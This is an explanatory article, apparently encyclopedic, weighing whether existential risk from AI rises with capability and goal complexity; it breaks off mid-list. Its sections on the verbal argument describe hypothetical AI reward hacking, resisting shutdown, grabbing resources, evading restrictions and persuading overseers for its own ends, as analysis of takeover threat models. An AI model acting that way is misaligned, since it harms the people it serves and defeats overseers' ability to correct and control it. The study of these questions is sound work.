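# Whether existential risk from AI rises with system intelligence and goal complexity

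## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many writers argue that an AI system that pursues goals becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable, as its goals become more complex and as it acts in richer environments, until it could cause either outcome.

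Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced worries of this kind in the early decades of computing, and experts still disagree about them. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree partly about what future machines will be like and partly because the claim's terms are ambiguous. "Goal complexity" has at least four meanings, and "risk" can refer to different quantities that can move in opposite directions.

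### Basic terms

Because the definition of existential risk includes the word "permanent", a loss of control over AI is existential only if humanity as a whole can never regain control. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar for loss of control. It defines the term as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (text reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute). An office could lose control of a scheduling program in that sense on Tuesday and regain it on Wednesday.

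An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Computer scientists define the word in many ways, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions. A very loose one, from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A stricter one requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without the behaviour being specified in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have human-like beliefs or desires, since a robot can cross a room purposefully without thinking about the room as a person would.

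Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers intended. For example, the designers of a delivery robot want parcels to reach their owners dry, intact and on time. All of that is hard to measure, so they train the robot to maximise the number of parcels registered as delivered by six o'clock. That count is a proxy goal, which is a goal that designers give a system or train it on in place of the one they intend. A robot that throws parcels over garden fences scores well on the count without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists reward hacking among the ways that people introduce misalignment while designing and developing a system.

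### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that later writers on AI keep returning to. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions from psychologists and looked for what the definitions had in common. In all of them, an individual deals with an environment it does not fully know beforehand, and succeeds or fails at something there. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

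In the formal version of the idea, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a right guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

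An agent's universal intelligence is then its performance summed over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Each $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that turns the same history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much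 as one that takes 20. The agent's score, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments in $E$.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all carry the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data should be preferred. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting affects which systems count as intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions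 have worked well.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a practical test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also treats it as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Any study that plots risk against "intelligence" therefore uses a stand-in, such as benchmark scores or model size, and its result holds for that stand-in.

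The formula measures capability, meaning what a system can achieve when it tries. The reward comes from outside the agent, so a high score shows that the agent is good at reaching goals set for it, but not which goals it would otherwise pursue. Concluding that a capable system is dangerous requires further premises, chiefly the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful).

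Complexity makes an environment difficult only when the complex parts are relevant to the goal. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex world, with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the agent always receives the maximum reward, even if it does nothing. The reward is part of the environment, so the formula uses a single term, $K(\mu)$, for the complexity of both the environment and the goal.

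### Where "goal complexity" comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which includes the complexity of both the goals and the environments. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) describes this definition as having a more practical, real-world emphasis than Legg and Hutter's.

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used almost the same phrase in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, use the word "agenticness" for how well a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" while people supervise it only lightly. They break it into four components:

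- **Goal complexity** is how challenging the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts questions into those two subjects.
- **Environmental complexity** concerns the settings in which the system can succeed, such as settings that involve many parties, long stretches of time or several tools. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
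- **Adaptability** is how well the system reacts to novel circumstances. Human customer-service staff can handle an unprecedented request, and automated rule-based systems mostly cannot.
- **Independent execution** is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention, as when a car drives itself under certain conditions.

All four are about what a system *can* do. In this usage, an AI system may have high goal complexity even when its current task is trivial, because it could handle harder and more varied ones. This is very different from the idea that a system is dangerous because the goal it actually pursues is complicated, but the two are easy to confuse. Shavit and colleagues also separate agenticness from performance on a given task and from generality, although their definition of goal complexity covers both difficulty and range and so seems to include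 some of each. They mostly assume that humans set the goals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four traits: autonomy (acting without external control), efficacy (causal impact on the environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks and domains an agent can handle). On goal complexity, a level 1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a level 2 agent pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions. A level 3 agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and a level 4 agent must balance and sequence many subgoals that may themselves be hard. A level 5 agent can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems as follows.

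| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chatbot without tools) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (language model with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A high grade for goal complexity does not indicate exceptional skill. AlphaGo played Go better than the best humans but gets only a 2, because its only goal is to win at Go. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, though it mastered no subject to that degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Waymo car tie on goal complexity, but the car acts directly on the physical world and ranks higher on efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link efficacy to the level of risk an agent introduces. They connect goal complexity instead to the difficulty of checking whether an agent is pursuing the right thing, which is harder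 for humans when the agent's goals involve long plans and trade-offs.

### Four senses of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention several ways to measure goal complexity, including the length of the goal's shortest description, the number of steps in a plan, and the number of criteria an agent must balance. These measures can give very different results for the same goal, and none of them captures how much of the world a goal affects.

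The delivery robot's designers could replace the parcel count with a page of instructions: bring each parcel to the right door, keep it dry, avoid people and dogs, ring the bell unless someone has left a note asking for quiet, and return before the battery runs low. By comparison, a company's owners could tell an agent that runs the whole company to maximise profit.

| Sense of "goal complexity" | Delivery robot | Company-running agent |
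| --- | --- | --- |
| Information needed to state the goal | A page of rules | Two words |
| Steps needed to reach it | A few dozen per parcel | Many thousands, over years |
| Scope of its demands on the world | A few streets, until the van is empty | Staff, suppliers, markets and perhaps lawmakers, with no natural stopping point |
| Number of criteria it combines | Five or more | One |

The robot's goal is more complex when measured by information or number of criteria, but the company agent's goal is more complex when measured by steps or scope. Anyone who holds that risk rises with goal complexity therefore has to specify which sense they mean before the claim can be used to rank these two machines.

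"Maximise profit" is short only for a reader who already knows what profit is. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on which machine runs the program, though Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits. That constant hardly matters for a long description, but for a two-word goal it could be much larger than the rest of the description.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than "achieve X". Suppose the owners now tell the company agent to maximise profit within the law, without spending more than a million dollars on any deal, and only until December. The goal takes more words to state and combines more criteria, but its scope is narrower. The added complexity makes the agent safer if danger comes from scope, but if danger comes from the difficulty of stating every condition correctly, each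 new condition adds a chance of error.

Environment complexity is a separate measure, the number of different states, actions and other agents in a system's surroundings. The same robot with the same page of rules faces far more of it in a city centre than in a hospital corridor.

### Risk as propensity, capability and reach

The EU's AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, which have different causes. The *Safety & Security Chapter* accordingly lists sources of risk under three headings: capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities include long-horizon planning and offensive cyber skills. Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, and include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to goal modification. Affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial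 Intelligence* also describes dangerous capabilities separately from misaligned behaviour, because a capable system can also cause mass harm through a malicious user or a simple failure.

Propensity is how often a system tends to behave in a given unwanted way, regardless of its capability. Reach is the set of actions, tools, resources and permissions that the system has in its setting, and is close to the Code's "affordances". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" is similar, but it combines reach with capability because it depends on both how much control an agent can exert and how consequential its environment is. They add that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on where developers deploy it and which tools they attach.

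An invented example shows why the split matters. A courier firm's robots make 10,000 deliveries a year and misbehave on 1 in 100. At $200 for a typical ruined parcel, those 100 incidents give an expected harm of $20,000 a year. The firm replaces the robots with an agent that takes 10,000 business decisions a year and misbehaves on 1 in 1,000, which makes 10 incidents. Because this agent can sign contracts and move money, a typical incident costs $50,000. The expected harm rises 25-fold to $500,000 a year, even though the rate of misbehaviour has fallen tenfold.

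In symbols, expected harm is

$$N \times p \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ is the propensity to misbehave on each, and $H$ is the average harm per incident, which depends on capability and reach. With $N$ fixed, expected harm rises whenever $H$ grows by a larger factor than $p$ shrinks. In the example $H$ grew 250-fold. Reach alone could have reversed the result: with spending limits that cap each loss at $1,000, the new agent's expected harm would be at most $10,000, half the old figure. Capability matters separately, because a clumsy agent with the same permissions would botch many of its bad deals before anybody signed them.

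Averages are a suitable measure for harms that a firm can pay for, but for a harm that nobody can undo, the chance that it happens even once matters more. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a harm on each task, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such harm over a million tasks is about 63 per cent. If the chance per task falls tenfold but the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, the overall chance passes 99.99 per cent.

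This arithmetic gives every incident the same weight, whether or not the incidents are related. But a hundred actions that all serve one unintended goal can build on each other, unlike a hundred random blunders. Coherence is the degree to which behaviour serves one consistent set of goals. Experimenters measure a related quantity, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

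### Three readings of the claim

**Risk always rises.** On this reading, every increase in capability or goal complexity raises existential risk, whatever else changes. The best argument for it is that the harm a system could do will grow faster than developers can improve its propensities. It is also the easiest reading to refute, because a single generation of systems that was both more capable and less dangerous than the one before would disprove it.

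**Risk rises, other things equal.** If two systems have the same propensity to misbehave, the same reach and the same safeguards, the more capable one is more dangerous. Actual risk could still fall year after year if developers' improvements to training and oversight reduce it faster than growing capability adds to it. The record of deployed systems cannot test the claim directly, because a new model usually differs from the old one in training, tools and oversight as well as capability. It is also hard to decide what to hold equal. A more capable system may follow its instructions better or find more loopholes in them, and either would change the propensity to misbehave that the comparison is supposed to hold fixed.

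**Risk rises only past a threshold.** An existential catastrophe might require several abilities together, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and withstanding attempts at shutdown. A system with most but not all of them would then pose almost no existential risk, and extra capability below the threshold might even make systems safer by making them more reliable. The *Safety & Security Chapter* allows for both a threshold and a gradual rise when it describes a capability-dependent risk as one that "increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier of model capabilities". If the threshold reading is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of future safety, because none would be expected below the threshold. But defenders of this reading need to say roughly where the threshold lies, or no observation short of a catastrophe could count for or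 against it.

The same reading need not apply to every variable. Someone could consistently think that risk rises steadily with the scope of a goal, rises with capability only past a threshold, and does not depend on the number of criteria.

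## The verbal argument that risk grows with capability

Most of the case for existential risk from AI consists of arguments in ordinary prose, without data or equations. Writers divide the case up differently, but the best-known versions share four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more capable than humans and that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their designers intended.
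3. For most goals, an agent does better if it has more resources and stays in operation, so these systems will have reasons to take what humans need and to resist shutdown.
4. In a conflict with humans, a sufficiently capable system will prevail.

If all four premises hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. Goal complexity does not appear in any of them, and capability appears in only two. Anyone who uses the argument to show that risk *rises* with either has to explain how each premise depends on it.

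### Building capable agents

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model represents fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would achieve. Carlsmith then argues from six premises about the period up to 2070:

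1. Such systems will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
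6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the chance that all six are true is the product of the six probabilities. Someone who gave every premise 60 per cent would get a total of just under 5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if they gave each one 80 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate, which he described as highly unstable, was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and over 10 per cent by May 2022.

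The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, argues that a very capable system would almost certainly pursue goals, though this is not obvious. *The Problem*, MIRI's full statement of the argument from 2025, describes solving problems over a long period as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. It gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that abandons any plan its opponent blocks but keeps playing to win. To finish long projects in a large and surprising world, a system has to keep going when it meets obstacles and be good at getting round them. On this account, goal pursuit becomes more likely as tasks take more steps and environments become more complex.

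Stockfish also shows that goal pursuit can exist without general ability, since it can only play chess. General ability without goal pursuit is harder to rule out than MIRI suggests. A system might answer extremely hard questions one at a time and pursue nothing in between. But the premise doesn't need goal pursuit to appear by itself, because long projects are valuable and the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that can carry them out.

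### Acquiring the wrong goals

The argument for the second premise usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward under that name in *The Superintelligent Will*. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is that a system could use that skill for any end, including counting grains of sand or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A system with very little memory could not hold a very complex set of motivations, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

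The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending this modest thesis and then relying on a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem likely. The criticism is fair when someone reasons as if developers picked goals at random from all possible ones. The thesis also doesn't imply that goals get worse as systems become more capable, only that greater capability doesn't guarantee better goals.

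MIRI gives two further reasons to expect a mismatch. The first is that human values are too complex for anyone to specify exactly, which makes it hard to choose the right goal (the "outer alignment" problem). The second is that it is hard to get a chosen goal into a system at all (the "inner alignment" problem). Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and MIRI expects this to produce unpredictable proxies for what they wanted. It compares the process to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

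Capability strengthens the premise by exposing existing mismatches. A slow, clumsy delivery robot can raise its parcel count only by delivering parcels. With the same goal, a stronger robot can throw parcels over fences, and one that can operate the firm's software could mark every parcel as delivered without leaving the depot. A more complex environment has a similar effect, because the robot meets more situations in which raising the count and satisfying the customer require different actions.

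### Resources and continued operation

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He used the example of a chess-playing robot in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more matter, energy and computing time, regardless of who owns them.

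Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence and described five things that would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and having more resources. Keeping the same goals helps because an agent whose goals changed would stop working towards its present ones.

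Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents are, other things being equal, more likely to recognise these means. Omohundro adds that they are more likely to get past restrictions. For instance, if programmers blocked a system's access to its own code, it might build a second program to change that code. The environment also matters, because a robot in an office can discover that it has an off switch, while a program whose environment is only a chessboard cannot.

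An agent with a reason to gather resources may have better reasons not to. Without efficient technology for collecting them, it may use more resources than it gains, or rivals may already have taken everything within reach. An agent that wants to calculate pi might even do best by cooperating with humans. But Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits.

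This possibility fits the threshold reading of the claim. It also makes the premise hard to test, since a weak system with a dangerous goal might behave just like a weak system with a harmless one. MIRI compares safety tests in artificial settings to watching someone play a board game to judge whether they would abuse great power. Researchers have used formal models of power-seeking, which have their own critics, to try to establish how many goals the premise holds for.

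### Prevailing in a conflict

MIRI's minimum picture of a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as humans. Each week, it would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow it down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. MIRI still expects an outcome like a war between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one.

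Carlsmith emphasises that an agent that seeks power would actively work against the people trying to stop it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Many writers support the premise by pointing to human dominance over chimpanzees, a comparison that Carlsmith finds "suggestive, but far from airtight".

Of the four premises, this one depends most directly on capability, specifically the system's capability relative to its opposition. A system that is twice as capable as last year's gains no advantage if the people and machines guarding against it have improved by the same amount. A more complex environment could help either side. The real world offers many more lines of attack than a chessboard, and defenders cannot anticipate them all, but it also contains more rivals who might get in the system's way.

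MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively in the near term. Carlsmith's estimate has different conditions and covers a different period, but the gap is so large that people can evidently accept the four premises in outline and still disagree widely about the size of the risk.

### The paperclip maximiser and four kinds of complexity

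The most famous example in this literature is an AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The goal is extremely simple, and Bostrom remarks that a system with a goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The example therefore appears to contradict the idea that risk rises with goal complexity, but whether it does depends on which kind of complexity is meant.

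The paperclip goal takes very little information to state, and the danger comes from what it leaves out, such as people, air and farmland. The complexity that matters here is in the values its designers failed to convey. Suppose those values amount to a hundred separate conditions and the designers have a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting all of them right is about 37 per cent. With ten conditions, it would be about 90 per cent. Real values don't form a list of independent items, and some omissions would do little harm, so mathematicians have studied when leaving out even one value leads to disaster. But the example shows how risk could rise with the complexity of the *intended* goal rather than the *actual* one. Adding correct detail to the actual goal would reduce the risk.

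An unintended goal may also be complicated. Evolution selected for a single simple outcome and produced people who enjoy slapstick comedy and prefer their ice cream frozen. But the argument works equally well if the unintended goal is simple.

The number of *steps* in a plan has a clearer effect on risk. A longer plan leaves more time for interruptions and more uses for spare resources. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future, so a system that finishes its task in one reply has little to gain from staying switched on afterwards. The argument therefore implies that risk rises with this kind of complexity, but longer plans also require more ability, so the effects of complexity and ability are hard to separate in practice.

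The paperclip maximiser is so destructive because of its goal's *scope*. No number of paperclips is ever enough, so it always has a use for more metal. Bostrom points out that limiting the number might not solve the problem. Suppose an agent has to make 32 paperclips and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If each inspection halves the remaining doubt, the first adds half a percentage point to its confidence, the second a quarter, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that maximises its chance of success and loses nothing by inspecting will keep inspecting and acquiring resources for more inspections.

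Even a slight reason to avoid inspections would change this. If avoiding an inspection were worth as much to the agent as a tenth of a percentage point of certainty, it would stop after three. The scope of a goal thus depends on how an agent treats effort and remaining doubt, as well as on any number in its instructions. Geographical limits have a similar weakness, because an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to defend it.

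By itself, the number of criteria an agent has makes little difference to the risk. Omohundro considers a chess robot that also plays checkers and so must weigh one game against the other. The two aims then work like a single score, and the robot can play neither game while it is off. Twenty aims would leave it with the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Extra criteria make an agent safer when they cover things people care about that its other aims would sacrifice.

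### Whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the argument. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They accept both premises but believe that "intelligence" means something different in each.

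They argue that "intelligence" in the premise about control means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities. They cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In the premise about goals, they argue, the word means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

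Müller and Cannon then try using each meaning throughout the argument. General intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. Humans sometimes reconsider their goals on ethical grounds, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and it might abandon a pointless goal such as making paperclips. If intelligence is instrumental throughout, it is hard to explain where the danger comes from. The Go program AlphaGo threatens nobody because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it could bribe its opponent or that it cannot win while it is switched off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that could realise such things could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

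Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It would need a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips, so it would usually conclude that keeping its present goal leads to more of them.

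Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it as true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. If "utility" means games of Go won, the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is also false. A superintelligent Go player would understand that statement perfectly and reject it.

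The reply has exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted a new goal, and offer it a mountain of paperclips for agreeing. Häggström takes the possibility of objective moral truths more seriously. Such truths would protect humanity only if they existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, knowing them compelled the agent to act on them, and they favoured human survival. If the only moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, a superintelligence might replace humans with something that could feel more of it. Häggström doubts that all these conditions hold but assigns them some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it.

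This reply repairs the logic, because an agent that successfully pursued one fixed goal in a wide range of environments would satisfy both premises and would also count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition. It does not show that real systems will have fixed final goals. Häggström admits some circularity in assuming that such goals are possible, and leaves open whether humans have any. Part of the objection also still holds, because AlphaGo would not become dangerous by getting better at Go. The argument applies only to systems whose capabilities extend to the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

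### Better understanding and better defences

Greater capability can also make a system safer. If a firm tells an agent to maximise profit, a crude one might take the instruction literally and commit fraud, while a more capable one would realise that the owners don't want that. Misbehaviour that comes from misunderstanding should therefore become less likely as capability rises.

MIRI answers that understanding human values is different from sharing them. A system could give all the right answers in an ethics test without caring about ethics. This is possible, but how often it happens depends on training. If developers reward systems for doing what people mean, a system that can work out what people mean has an advantage. But if a system has acquired some other goal, the same understanding would help it predict what its overseers will check. Greater capability therefore makes a system less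 likely to misunderstand people, but it could move the system's aims either closer to human values or further from them.

The people who guard against dangerous AI can use capable systems too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this contest as a gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ stands for the capabilities of AI systems at time $t$ that could have serious consequences. $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt what those systems do. Nobody has a common unit for them, so the formula is shorthand and cannot produce a number. Control may still be adequate when the gap widens, if existing safeguards have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be too large.

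Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards. MIRI rejects plans that rely on AI systems whose own alignment is uncertain to align more powerful ones. Its objection is weaker for tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding a software flaw and showing that a repair works.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive. Their version of the argument also has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, which could happen in four main ways.

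| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Talent, money and recent progress all point towards further improvement |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | The whole world would have to agree, although everyone wants the benefits |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and humans plan to control AI, so goals are likely to conflict |
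| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

These stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If the layers are equally reliable, each would need at least an 82 per cent chance of holding to bring the risk below one in a thousand. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that nobody can rule out a significant risk without unreasonable confidence in these stories. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable private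 freedom, so their definition of failure is narrower than a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

Capability affects the layers differently. The two plateaus work by limiting capability. Oversight becomes harder as systems become more powerful, which supports the view that risk rises with capability, all else being equal. Alignment need not become harder in the same way, because a very powerful system with suitable goals would not try to destroy anyone.

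This approach deliberately shifts the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk, which helps expose unexamined optimism but does not make the second premise more likely. The argument also depends heavily on its definition of "extremely powerful", which covers systems with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten human survival. This leaves open how much of that power intelligence alone could provide.

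### Intelligence without access, resources or coordination

Sienicki and Sienicki deny that a more capable AI is necessarily more dangerous. For systems that act on their own, they examine four properties besides capability. Autonomy is how far a system can choose and carry out actions without human approval. Access is its means of affecting the outside world. Persistence is how long it can keep operating, and strategic competence is its ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them. The strength of the surrounding safeguards also matters. For instance, a model that can only read a database cannot alter the records directly, however intelligent it is.

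An intelligent system's power also depends on resources, authority and coordination. A system may need money, computers or human helpers to carry out a plan. An agent that recommends a contract has less authority than one that signs it, because a person can still reject the recommendation. Large effects often depend on many organisations and machines acting together, or on failures that spread between them. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat any of these conditions as necessary for every disaster. A limited system in a critical role could do great harm, and one that only produces text could influence people who act on its advice.

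They also distinguish severe damage from an existential outcome. People live in many places and circumstances, so even a global disaster would probably leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and anyone arguing for permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never regain their influence. The premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict isn't enough by itself to establish either outcome. For extinction, MIRI adds that a victorious AI would have reasons to remove potential rivals and that its industrial projects could make the Earth uninhabitable.

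MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried underground without network connections or human contact could be harmless. But it would also be useless, and companies build AI to have large effects on the world, so they will give it access. Omohundro expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find ways around any remaining restrictions. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that some systems may be able to obtain more resources during use, so they want continuing enforcement of limits on access.

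The disagreement is largely about whether a system can use its capability to gain reach. Suppose a firm lets its AI agent draft contracts but not sign them. A weak agent produces poor drafts, which the manager throws away. A highly persuasive one might talk the manager into signing a contract that serves the agent's own ends. Both agents have the same formal permissions, but the rule restrains the weak one much more effectively.

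## The comparison with humans and other animals

Humans are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than leopards, but their other abilities have let them farm, log or build on much of the planet's land without permission from any other species. The survival of most large wild animals now depends on human decisions. Writers on AI risk often cite this history as evidence that a more capable system will end up controlling less capable ones.

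Stuart Russell calls the worry the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now depend on human goodwill. Other writers have used other animals, often to make different points.

| Comparison | What happens | Point it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorillas (Stuart Russell) | One ape's descendants decide whether the other apes survive | Making something more intelligent than oneself can mean losing control |
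| Chimpanzees | Two similar animals, one with a brain about three times larger, have vastly different power | A modest gap in ability can produce an enormous gap in power |
| Ants | Builders destroy an ant hill without feeling anything about ants | Harm requires only indifference, not hatred |
| Sparrows and an owl (Nick Bostrom) | Sparrows go looking for an owl egg before anyone knows how to tame an owl | People should solve the control problem first |
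| A tiger cub (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) | Someone raises a charming cub that will be able to kill them as an adult | Good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence about a strong one |

The owl and the tiger are dangerous because of their talons and teeth, and neither has to be smarter than whoever raises it. Only the comparisons with apes and ants therefore bear on whether intelligence brings power.

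### The argument from analogy

Spelled out, the argument from the gorillas goes like this:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than gorillas.
2. Humans control what happens to gorillas because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligent AI would be far more intelligent than humans.
4. So a superintelligent AI would probably control what happens to humans.

Gorillas are endangered but still exist, so the argument bears most directly on the existential risk of humans permanently losing control of the future. It needs a further step to support a risk of human extinction.

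An analogy is only as good as the similarities that its conclusion depends on. This one needs at least five:

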